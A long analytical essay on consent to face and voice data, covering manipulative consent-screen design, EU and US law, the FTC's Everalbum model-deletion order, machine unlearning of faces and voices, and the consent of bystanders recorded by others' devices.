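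Stirring is the hardest category to apply, because almost any wording has a tone. National Law Review's *EDPB on Dark Patterns* (2022) criticized the board for objecting to attempts to make dry legal texts more enticing, citing an example in its draft of a chatty prompt that encouraged users to pick a profile photo. The criticism is partly fair, since the GDPR calls for plain language and few people read the dry version. A workable rule is to write both answers in the same tone. A screen that offers "Find every photo of your kids in seconds" beside "Don't create face templates" breaks this rule, because the first answer describes a benefit while the second uses a technical term.

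### Facebook's 2018 request, screen by screen

In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Facebook asked its European users whether they wanted to switch on face recognition, which it had withdrawn from the EU in 2012. *Deceived by Design* (2018), a report by the government-funded Norwegian Consumer Council, examines these screens and similar ones from Google and Microsoft, as they appeared that April and May.

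The request appeared in a pop-up, where a bright blue box urged users to accept face scanning (Fortune, 2018). There was no equivalent button for refusing. Users who wanted to refuse had to click "manage data settings", a label that did not mention refusal, and then decline on another page. Refusing therefore took at least two clicks, compared with one for accepting.

Facebook also warned users who wanted to decline that, if they kept face recognition off, it would be unable to use the technology "if a stranger uses your photo to impersonate you" (Al-Heeti, 2018). This was true, because Facebook couldn't spot a face without a template to compare it with. But the warning presented refusal as the loss of a protection, although European users had gone without the feature for six years and refusing would have changed nothing for them. They could also still report an impostor themselves. Loss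 aversion would make this framing more effective than an offer of a new benefit.

The warning was also one-sided. Someone deciding whether to provide a face template might want to know that it could identify them in other people's pictures, or that they couldn't replace it after a leak. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that Facebook, Google and Microsoft all left out or played down key information in their pop-ups, and that none of them let users freely postpone the decision. A user who had opened Facebook to read a message had to deal with the question first.

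The Council's scorecard has six tests:

- no privacy-intrusive option preselected
- as many clicks to refuse as to accept
- colours and symbols that don't favour the intrusive option
- wording that doesn't favour it
- no warnings attached to the privacy-friendly option
- a clear way to decide later and use the service in the meantime

Facebook's face recognition request did well on at most one of the six tests, preselection, because the feature was off beforehand. A company with good defaults can therefore still fail the other five.

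Facebook's design made refusing take longer than accepting, warned only about what users would lose by refusing, and highlighted the "Accept" button. The warning or the button alone would be hard to condemn, since Facebook could reasonably argue that people ought to know what they will miss and that a blue button is ordinary web design. The short line about impersonation would be fair if the screen also described the risks of accepting, and a blue "Accept" would matter less next to a grey "Refuse" of the same size. The Council doubted that consent given under these conditions was explicit, informed and freely given. Consumer groups in several European countries asked their national regulators to investigate, and American groups wrote to the FTC.

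The Council documented the screens but did not measure their effect, and it cautioned that other users may have seen different versions. The opt-in figure Facebook published in 2021 doesn't measure that effect either, because it includes Europeans who answered on these screens.

### How much the design changes the answer

Most experiments that compare consent screens used cookie banners, because websites show them to everyone and can easily vary them.

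In a field test on a German shopping website, Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie banner's position, choices and wording for more than 80,000 visitors (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019). More people accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company individually. Highlighting or preselecting the accepting option also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies if sites asked about each purpose and preselected nothing. That figure is so low partly because visitors could ignore the banner and keep shopping, whereas someone setting up face unlock usually can't ignore the consent screen.

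*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) isolated the design that Facebook used. Forty people saw eight common versions of a consent pop-up as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the first page, so that people had to click through to refuse, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat along its edge. The sample was small and mostly young and educated, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change to the button closely matches what companies do in practice.

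Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told nearly 2,000 Americans that they had been enrolled in a paid identity-theft protection plan, then let them accept or decline it. With a neutral screen, about 11% accepted. With a mildly steering screen, whose buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", about 26% did. With an aggressive version, which made people sit through several more screens before they could refuse, about 42% did. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. The aggressive version angered people but the mild one did not, so a regulator that waits for complaints would mostly hear about the most aggressive designs.

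In their first experiment, Graßl and colleagues found no clear effect from three designs meant to steer people toward agreeing to cookies: a preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" button in place of "Do Not Agree". They asked 228 people in the UK to rate the look of eight news websites, each of which opened with a cookie request. The requests combined the designs in every possible way. People agreed in 93.8% of cases, and only 4% of participants gave different answers on different sites.

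Nearly everyone already agreed, so the designs had little room to raise the figure. The estimates were also very imprecise. Preselecting "Agree" could plausibly have done anything from halving the odds of agreement to multiplying them by more than six. The experiment therefore can't show that steering towards "Agree" is harmless. The researchers suggest that years of daily banners had trained people to agree, and that this habit overrode the designs. Participants said they had not read the request at all in 40% of cases and had read it completely in only 10%.

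Graßl and colleagues then reversed the designs to favour privacy, called them "bright patterns", and tested them on 255 new participants. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36% of people now varied their answers. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal. Hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied the odds by about 2.6, which means a person otherwise equally likely to accept or refuse would refuse about 72% of the time. A blue "Do Not Agree" button made no noticeable difference.

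A larger French experiment came to a different conclusion about emphasis. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested six banner designs on 3,947 people. Highlighting the option to decline substantially affected people's choices. The designs also influenced what people chose afterwards on a neutral banner. If steering carries over in this way, someone who has just clicked through several slanted consent screens may give a biased answer even to a neutral question about a face scan.

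In the second experiment by Graßl and colleagues, which used bright patterns to steer people toward refusing, people misremembered 15.3% of their choices, compared with 2.6% in the first. Many of them may have refused as automatically as others had agreed. A choice made on a screen that hides "Yes" is therefore no better evidence of what people want. Hiding "Yes" is still safer, because the GDPR does not require a company to prove that a refusal was informed. Someone who refuses by mistake can also agree later, whereas someone who agrees by mistake may have a face template on a server without knowing it.

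People's sense of control is also a poor guide to whether a consent screen steers them. When Graßl and colleagues hid an option behind "Manage options", participants reported slightly more control over their data, perhaps because the extra menu looked like a set of choices. A company could truthfully report that users felt in control even though its screen steered them. It would learn more by testing whether users remember their choices and regret them, as Machuletz and Böhme did with their cookie dialogs.

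### Newer tactics

Companies change their banners when regulators object to a particular design. Guo (2026), in *ConsentDiff at Scale*, took monthly snapshots of 2,400 websites for nine months. After enforcement announcements, the share of banners with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8. Most sites that hid the reject option and then changed their design switched to banners with several steps or fold-out sections, which can still make refusing slower. Some of the measured change is error, because the software that classified the banners missed about a quarter of the hidden reject buttons and would have recorded some unchanged banners as changed.

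Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, looked for tactics that earlier tools could not detect. Their software visited websites between January and October 2025, clicked their cookie banners and recorded which cookies the sites set. It found 838 banners on popular European sites.

| Tactic | Share of the European banners |
|---|---|
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting, or isn't possible | 61% |
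| The site sets cookies before the visitor answers | 44% |
| The software could find no way to withdraw consent | 42% |
| Cookies persist after the visitor refuses | 23% |
| Refusing costs money | 8% |

Of the banners that offered a way to withdraw, 57% made withdrawing harder than Singh and colleagues think the law allows. Only about a quarter of all banners passed on both counts. Their test was strict, since a banner failed if its first page did not mention the right to withdraw. The figure for cookies that persist after refusal may also include harmless cookies, such as one that remembers the refusal. The software detected no highlighted accept buttons, which is hard to believe of the web in 2025, so its zero counts for older tactics deserve little weight.

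Several of these tactics do not depend on how the question looks. A site can show a balanced banner and still set tracking cookies after a visitor clicks "Reject". Similarly, a photo app could offer a clear "No" to face grouping, then release an update that computes face templates even for users who chose it. Users could not see this on the screen, so a regulator would have to inspect what the software does.

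### From cookies to faces and voices

None of these experiments tested requests for face or voice data, so their effect sizes can't be applied directly to an app that requests a face template. The effects would probably be in the same direction.

Habit is the clearest difference between cookie requests and requests for face data. People answer cookie requests every day but are rarely asked for face data, so they have less of a reflex to agree. This could help them, because an unfamiliar question gets more attention. It could also make the design matter more, since the habit of agreeing may have hidden the design's effects in the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues. The identity-theft plan is a closer comparison than any cookie banner, because people rarely make that decision and it has consequences. Even mild steering more than doubled acceptance of the plan.

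Consent to biometric data also carries higher stakes than consent to cookies, but that doesn't guarantee caution. Most FC Barcelona members who completed the club's census online agreed to a face or voice profile, though one complained of having no choice. The risk of a biometric template is remote and hard to picture, while the quicker login is immediate. It is also a real benefit, whereas Graßl and colleagues deliberately wrote cookie requests that offered no benefit for agreeing. A high acceptance rate for face unlock is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than a high rate for tracking cookies.

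Before an app can use a phone's camera or microphone, the operating system shows its own request, a step that websites lack for cookies. The request puts "allow" and "don't allow" on one screen, and the app can't redesign it. But the app can show its own screen just beforehand, such as "Tap Allow to find your memories", and users may then take the system's request for the whole decision. Allowing the camera gives the app access to pictures, but it is not an express statement about biometric templates. Someone may have granted access months earlier to photograph a receipt. Face grouping also works on pictures already in the app, so the system may show no request when grouping starts.

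A company could measure the effect of steering in its own product by randomly showing new users either a balanced or a steering request for face grouping. A week later, it would ask them what they had agreed to and whether they would choose it again. If the steering version produced more face templates but more of its users were surprised to learn that they had agreed, the company would have strong evidence that it could not rely on their consent.

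### The current rules and the Digital Fairness Act

The GDPR covers deceptive design through its conditions for valid consent and Article 25's duty to build data protection into the product, though no article addresses the practice specifically. California's privacy statute is more direct and does not count agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent. Colorado has a similar rule.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, bars online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces. The ban covers only platforms, so it would not apply to a private photo-storage app. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, so most consent screens fall outside it, even on a social network.

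The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would narrow these gaps. It would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law, into a regulation that applies directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit all traders from designing online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An annex would list designs that always count as unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The Commission could also investigate widespread cross-border infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with a maximum of 4% under the GDPR.

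Public discussion has focused on shopping. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) cited fake notifications and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions as examples from the draft, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentioned false claims that a product has nearly sold out. Whatever the final list contains, a face-scan request that hides the option to refuse could still break the general ban in Article 10.

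The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would make it harder for a company to argue that giving up a face template without payment is not an economic decision and so falls outside consumer law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that unfair-practices law protects. Someone who accepts a scan to keep using an app has probably made one. Sibony and colleagues also point to Article 29, which would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's digital chapter. That could help against the pattern in Guo's data, where a site removes one obstacle and adds another.

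The act would also forbid traders to target advertising with profiles that use special category data. This would extend a ban that already applies to online platforms and remove one commercial reason for steering people towards a voice template.

The act would not cover employers' screens, because it applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers. Data protection and employment law would still govern a meeting assistant that steers staff into enrolling their voices. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers the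 whole package, from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so the benefit of better consent screens cannot be separated out.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the EU's governments still have to agree on a text, and the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so it is unlikely to apply before 2028. Until then, a regulator that objects to a request for face data in the EU because it steers the answer still has to show that the resulting consent fails the GDPR's tests.

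## Consent to training and what withdrawal can undo

If a user lets the photo app train on their pictures and withdraws consent a year later, the company must stop training on the pictures and, in most cases, delete them. By then the user's face may exist in the company's systems in four forms: the picture itself, a template computed from it, a copy in a training set, and the picture's influence on a model's weights. Staff can find and erase the first three. The influence on the weights is spread across millions of numbers, and nobody can identify the part that came from one person.

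### Four traces

| What remains | What deleting it means | Cost to the company | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or recording | Erasing it from the live service, from derived files such as thumbnails, and from backups as they expire | Low | The user asks for a copy of their data, or an auditor searches the storage |
| Template | Erasing the string of numbers and any template averaged from it | Low, though the user loses the feature | The system stops recognising the user, or an auditor searches the template database |
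| Copy in a training set | Removing it from every version of the set, including copies held by contractors | Moderate, because the company needs a record of whose file is where | An auditor compares the set's index with the list of withdrawals |
| Influence on weights | Retraining without the data, or altering the model until the influence is negligible | High for a large model | Statistical tests, which can miss it |

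Deleting a template achieves little while the app still has the picture, because it can compute a new template almost immediately. Deleting only the picture has a similar weakness. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, a study of forgetting in face recognition, cite attacks that turn a stored template back into a face image good enough to pass as the person.

Companies often remove account names from training sets, which protects people if the set leaks but makes it hard to find one person's pictures when that person withdraws consent. The usual solution is a separate, well-guarded key that links each file to an account. That key is itself personal data, and a company that deletes it may be unable to honour a withdrawal.

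The weights are difficult because of how training works. At each step the software measures the model's error on a small batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the error on this batch)

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so every later step depends on every earlier one. A company can't just subtract one picture's adjustment at the end, because the later adjustments would have been different without that picture. The one method that certainly works is retraining from scratch on the remaining data, which researchers call exact unlearning. Öztürk and colleagues also describe a form of it that takes less computation, in which a company splits its data into shards and trains on each separately, so that a deletion affects only the shard that held the person's data. With 50 shards,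 the company would redo about a fiftieth of the work, but each part of the model would also learn from only a fiftieth of the examples, which usually makes it less accurate.

Many companies replace their models every few months anyway, so they can leave withdrawn users' data out of the next training run at almost no extra cost. The data's influence disappears when the old model is retired. This is slower than most users probably expect, but a company could make and keep such a promise.

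### Features that work without training on the user

Most features work without training on the user's data. Face grouping, for example, runs each picture through a trained model without changing its weights, so a user who refuses training still gets working albums. Öztürk and colleagues' model matched 91.2% of picture pairs from people who were not in its training set, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000.

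Much voice cloning now requires no training on the speaker, because zero-shot systems imitate a voice from a recording supplied with the request. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) warn in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* that such systems can reproduce the voices of people who never agreed to it.

Services that train or fine-tune a separate model for each customer, as some avatar tools do, are the exception. *Processing of personal data in the context of artificial intelligence models* (2025), a guide by the Polish consultancy ODO 24, covers the EDPB's example of a model fine-tuned on one person's voice to mimic it. The board treats such a model as personal data without further inquiry because its purpose is to produce that person's voice.

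A personal model is also the easiest kind to delete. The recordings affect only the weights in one customer's file, so the company can erase that file and the recordings. The customer can check the deletion by requesting a new sentence, which should fail. Deletion does not remove copies that other people have made of narrations the customer already published.

### How broad a yes to training can be

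A company that relies on consent needs separate consent to train on everyone's uploads, but it often can't say in advance what it will build. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the board adopted on 15 April as a draft for consultation, allow two forms of consent when research projects aren't yet fully defined. Under *broad consent*, a person agrees to the use of their data in a certain area of research before anyone knows the specific projects. The controller has to follow the ethical standards of the field and add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. Under *dynamic consent*, the controller asks again about each project as it takes shape. The board accepts either form for special category data if the consent is explicit, so a person could in principle agree to let researchers use their face template for "research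 into errors in face recognition".

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that, under the draft, a controller must seek additional consent when later research goes beyond what people could reasonably expect from the first request, and must check whether payments undermine voluntary consent. Hogan Lovells, which also summarised the draft, reports that commercially funded projects can still count as scientific research. A drug company's clinical trial qualifies, but a retailer's analysis of its own sales figures does not.

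The draft lists six factors for deciding what counts as genuine research, and ordinary product training looks closer to the retailer. A company that tests a new method for reducing errors on darker skin and publishes the results may well qualify, but one that retrains its recogniser on last month's uploads probably doesn't, even if it labels the setting "research". Yoti's research box would have failed in either case, because leaving a box ticked is not consent, even where broad consent is enough.

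Research status would also affect withdrawal. A controller may refuse to erase data needed for research if it has appropriate safeguards and erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person's picture from a set of 100,000 faces would rarely have that effect, but retraining a finished model after each withdrawal might. A company would therefore have a better argument for refusing to retrain than for keeping the picture.

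### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it and a user who withdraws has nothing left in it to erase. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB when that is the case. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) rejects the view that trained models are always anonymous. A model qualifies only if two things are both very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model directly
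- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not

Under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) Opinion 28/2024, an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, are both "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National regulators decide case by case from the company's documentation, which might show how it limited the data it collected, prevented extraction and tested the model against attacks. The CNIL has published a method for this assessment in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the EDPB left special category data out of the opinion's scope, so the board has not said how the test applies to a model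 trained on face templates.

What a company keeps after training a face recogniser affects how much biometric data it still holds. While training Öztürk and colleagues' model, the software held a row of 512 numbers for each of the 100,000 people in the training set and pushed each person's pictures towards that person's row. By the end, each row points in nearly the same direction as the person's own template, so a company that stored the rows would have something very close to a template of everyone it trained on. The finished recogniser doesn't need the rows, so deleting them seems the least a company should do before it calls the model anonymous. It is harder to tell whether anyone could extract a face from the rest of the model, and the answer may change as attacks improve.

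An anonymous model can still recognise a person who withdrew consent to training, and could do so even if it had never been trained on their pictures. The EDPB's test concerns what the model retains about people in the training set, but a user who objects to face recognition may care more about what a model can do with future photographs of them. Withdrawing consent to training does not address that, so the user has to refuse matching or have their templates deleted.

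The EDPB took up the question of anonymity again in July 2026, in draft guidelines. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the board now takes a relative approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with them. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, says the board was following the CJEU's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. On that approach, a model might be anonymous for a customer who receives only the weights, but personal data for the photo app, which also holds the accounts and the original pictures. The 2024 opinion considers means available to the controller "or another person", which sounds stricter, and the board will have to reconcile the two in the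 final guidelines.

After a user withdraws consent, the earlier training stays lawful if the consent was valid at the time. But if the model isn't anonymous, each further use of it processes the user's data, and the company no longer has consent for that. The company then has to retrain the model, alter it until the user's data can't be obtained from it, or stop using it.

### Models trained on unlawful data

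The position is different if the consent was never valid, for example if the photo app trained its recogniser on the pictures of users who had merely left a setting on. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, regulators have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too. If another company uses the model, regulators consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. A company that buys a face recognition model therefore takes a risk if it ignores how its supplier got the faces. If the company that trained the model makes it truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it.

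The rule for anonymous models looks generous, because a company could train on faces it had no right to use, anonymise the model and keep the product. But regulators can still act against the training itself, according to the board. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, lists fines, temporary limits on processing, deletion of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. It is also fair to say that once nobody can extract a person's data from the model, the GDPR has nothing of theirs left to protect. That argument is stronger for a chatbot whose training data happened to include some names than for a recogniser whose commercial value came from the faces. In the United States, the FTC had already taken a blunter approach to a case of this kind.

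### Everalbum and the order to delete models

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, in February 2017 it launched "Friends", a feature that grouped users' pictures by face and let them tag people by name, and switched it on for everyone.

From May 2018, Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, which all have laws on biometric data, choose whether to turn on face recognition. For everyone else the feature stayed on until April 2019 with no way to turn it off, even though Everalbum was telling users that it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it. Everalbum evidently knew how to offer the choice, but withheld it from users whose law did not clearly require it.

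According to the lawyers Millar and Marshall, the FTC alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum combined photographs from its Ever app with millions from public sources and used the resulting datasets to develop face recognition. The company used the technology in Ever and also sold it to businesses, first as Ever AI and later as Paravision, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's collection of case summaries. The law firm Hunton (2021) adds that the company did not share users' pictures with those businesses. But the pictures had already influenced the weights of the models behind the technology, and a user who deleted every picture would not have changed those weights.

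Everalbum had promised to delete the pictures and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

The FTC announced a settlement on 11 January 2021, by a vote of 5 to 0, and finalised it that May. Under the order, Everalbum had to delete:

- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings, or templates, of users who had not given express consent
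- the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos

The company also had to get express consent before using face recognition on users' pictures. *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, led with the unusual part of the order, the deletion of the algorithms.

The FTC did not have to show that the models contained anyone's personal data. Under the EDPB's test, Everalbum might have kept its recogniser by arguing that nobody could extract a face from the weights. The FTC's order took the recogniser away because of how the company had obtained the training data. This remedy stops a company from profiting from a broken promise, and it is much easier to define than partial forgetting, since a company either has the model file or doesn't. Regulators still need to check successor models, because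 engineers commonly start a new model from an old one's weights.

Deleting a whole model also discards what it learned from willing users and public photographs, so it is a poor remedy when one person withdraws valid consent. The FTC's case against Everalbum, like its earlier case over Facebook's face recognition, rested on deception, so it does not establish that training on pictures without asking is unlawful in itself. No court ruled on the FTC's theory because Everalbum settled.

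### Making a model forget a face

Machine unlearning is an option between leaving a trained model alone and deleting it. It aims to remove chosen people from the model without changing how the model works otherwise. Removal can mean that the model behaves as if their pictures had never been in the training set, or that it can no longer recognise them. These goals are very different for a face recogniser, because a model retrained without a person's pictures can still recognise that person.

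Removing a person from a face recognition model can look easier in experiments with a fixed list of names than it is in products that recognise strangers. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports a test with 80,000 pictures of 200 people, in which the model had to forget one of them. Methods with access to the other people's pictures easily matched a model retrained from scratch. But a product that recognises strangers has no fixed list, and *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) reports that existing methods did little to break up the cluster that such a model forms from one person's pictures.

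Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland ran the most demanding test so far. They trained a recogniser on 100,000 people and then tried to make it fail on 1,000 others. For each of the 1,000, they used 80% of the pictures to alter the model and held back 20% to test whether the method worked on pictures it had not seen, as it would have to with new camera footage. They also removed near-identical shots.

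Two of the methods compared worked best, in different ways. *Hard dispersion* finds, for each picture, the most similar other picture of the same person and pushes the two apart. The *orthonormal frame* assigns each picture a fixed direction, nearly at right angles to all the others, and pulls the picture's string of numbers towards it. Two pictures of one person then score about as low for similarity as pictures of two strangers.

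The table shows the results, as percentages, for forgetting 1,000 people. The match columns use a setting that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The search columns show how often the system found the right person in a gallery that included 50,000 strangers, at an equally strict setting.

| Model | Forgotten people matched, pictures used in the forgetting | Forgotten people matched, held-back pictures | People in the original training set, found in a search | Other people, found in a search |
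|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 |
| NegGrad+ (a general unlearning method) | 99.8 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| CURE | 35.1 | 25.6 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7 | 12.8 | 93.3 | 64.9 |
| Orthonormal frame | 0.0 | 10.6 | 69.4 | 55.3 |

The orthonormal frame made the seen pictures unrecognisable, but about one in ten pairs of new pictures still matched. At a looser threshold of one false match in 100, 38.0% matched. The frame also damaged the product. When the system had to forget 5,000 people, it found only 44.7% of the people it had trained on.

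With hard dispersion, by comparison, the system found slightly more of the people in the training set than before, but its rate for people in neither group fell from 74.4% to 64.9%. A real service would have many people in neither group, since the model would not have been trained on most new customers.

*CURE* (2025) reported that its method, which needs no labels saying who is in each picture, beat other label-free methods at both forgetting and preserving accuracy. The method's collapse in tests by Öztürk and colleagues is some evidence against it, but not conclusive, because they gave every method the same training budget instead of using each one's published settings.

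They also tested whether forgotten people could be recognized again. Someone who still knows which old pictures show the same person, perhaps from an album, can average those pictures' strings into one template. With that template, the share of new pictures scoring above the threshold rose from 1% to 27% for the orthonormal frame, and from 12% to 95% for another of their methods, which gives each picture its own class. A company that alters its model but keeps old templates in a database therefore loses much of the benefit of the change.

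Each method also shifted everyone else's scores in a characteristic way, so an outsider who knew the original model could tell that someone had altered it. The field as a whole also struggles to prove that a model has forgotten someone's data. A common check, membership inference, tests whether a model does suspiciously well on a given picture, which suggests that the picture was in its training data. Öztürk and colleagues cite research showing that widely used versions of this test miss vulnerable individuals, and that a dishonest provider can pass verification while keeping the information.

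Offering this as a right is also difficult because making the model fail on someone takes many rounds of training on that person's pictures, sorted by identity. A person who withdraws consent would have to let the company keep processing their face for a while longer, and would probably have to consent to that explicitly. That may be reasonable for someone who fears surveillance, but it is a new request and doesn't follow from the withdrawal.

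### Making a model forget a voice

The same problem arises in zero-shot voice cloning, where removing a speaker from the training set doesn't stop the system from imitating them. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes a method called TGU that retrains the model to produce speech in a random voice when given a recording of a protected speaker. The voice is random because a consistent substitute would reveal that the speaker was protected. The paper also introduces spk-ZRF, a measure of this randomness. For the remaining speakers, the similarity between the clone and the real voice fell by only 2.6%, and the words stayed about as intelligible.

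Lee and colleagues' system, TruS, avoids retraining by intervening while the model generates speech. It steers the internal signals that carry the speaker's identity away from the protected voice and leaves features such as rhythm and emotion alone. It worked on speakers both in and outside the training set, which makes it practical for a service that receives new objections every day.

TruS controls what the service produces but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the control. A service also has to know which voices to suppress, which in practice means keeping a recording or numerical description of each person who objected, even though they may not want the company to hold one. For a cloning service run on the company's own servers, controlling the output is still likely to be the more useful protection, since most of the harm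 comes from what the service produces.

### The suit over Meta's glasses

A suit filed on 4 September 2026 in federal court in Chicago concerns all four traces. The plaintiffs are an Illinois father and his son and a California father and his daughter. According to a summary of the complaint by their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), they allege that Meta took images people had uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, extracted biometric data from them and stored the results. They also allege that Meta used the images to train and test NameTag, a face recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train its image generators, Emu and Muse Image. They say Meta did this without the written notice and consent that the Illinois biometric act requires. The proposed classes reach back to September 2021 and would cover anyone in the United States whose image was uploaded to these services.

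The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, drawing on reporting by Wired, reports that NameTag is meant to turn a face in view of the glasses into a faceprint and compare it with faceprints on the wearer's phone, in a database that Meta can update. The feature was in the app, but Meta had not enabled it. Meta told Wired that the suit is "without merit and misrepresents" its work, and that it has been open about how it uses people's information to build AI.

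The suit's claim about the glasses looks stronger than its claim about image generators. If Meta did compare faceprints from Facebook pictures with faces seen through the glasses, that would be close to the conduct behind the Tag Suggestions settlement. The claim about image generators requires the court to accept that training one creates biometric identifiers, although the purpose is to draw faces, not measure them. In the Messenger case, Judge Illston took the view that the Illinois act applies if data could identify someone. That view would help the plaintiffs, but a court in Illinois doesn't have to follow a judge in California.

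Users may also struggle to prove that their own pictures were involved. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over face data and AI training, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photographs and that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from the act. The argument about photographs is a serious obstacle, because users can't see inside a training set and the tests for detecting one picture's influence on a model are unreliable. The FTC could demand Everalbum's records before it brought its complaint, but private plaintiffs normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can see a company's files. They would need the index linking accounts to training data, which a company also needs to honour a withdrawal.

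## Where consent cannot do the job

Many people whose faces and voices AI products process are never asked for consent, because the camera or microphone belongs to someone else. Some legal scholars also question the consent of people who are asked, arguing that nobody can validly agree to some uses of face recognition, or that most consent to data processing is a fiction.

### People recorded by someone else's device

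The argument about bystanders runs as follows:

1. Under the GDPR, consent is an indication of the wishes of the person whose data a controller processes.
2. A device that recognises faces or voices has to process everyone it encounters, including strangers.
3. Strangers see no consent screen, so they indicate nothing.
4. The owner's consent therefore covers the owner and nobody else.

A face recognition system has to process the faces of people who have not consented in order to recognize those who have. A doorbell that announces "Anna is at the door" can't tell beforehand whether a visitor is Anna, so it has to compute a biometric template for every face, including a courier's, and compare it with Anna's. The EDPB's 2019 guidance on video cameras gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to spot VIP guests who have explicitly consented. To find them, the hotel scans everyone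 else too, so the system is unlawful unless the other guests have also consented.

Smart glasses extend the problem to strangers in public. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to a public face search engine and showed that they could find strangers' names and addresses. The glasses show a small light while recording, and in 2021 the Irish and Italian regulators asked whether people would notice it. Even a bright light only shows passers-by that someone is filming, without giving them a way to consent or refuse.

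The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity", so it doesn't apply to someone who films a birthday party. The CJEU read this exemption narrowly in *Ryneš* (2014). František Ryneš had mounted a camera on his house in the Czech Republic after attackers broke his windows, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The court held that filming a public space is not purely personal, although the owner's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property could still justify it. In 2021 an English county court heard a similar case about an Oxford man whose Ring devices recorded his neighbour. The judge accepted the video from his doorbell but found the sound recording excessive, because the microphone picked up conversations well beyond his door.

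A doorbell that recognises people on the pavement creates a heavier duty than one that only records footage, because legitimate interest can't lift the GDPR's Article 9 ban on using biometric data to identify people. The owner would need explicit consent from every passer-by, so the only lawful course is usually to leave face recognition off. An indoor camera that sees only the household and its visitors probably falls under the GDPR's household exemption.

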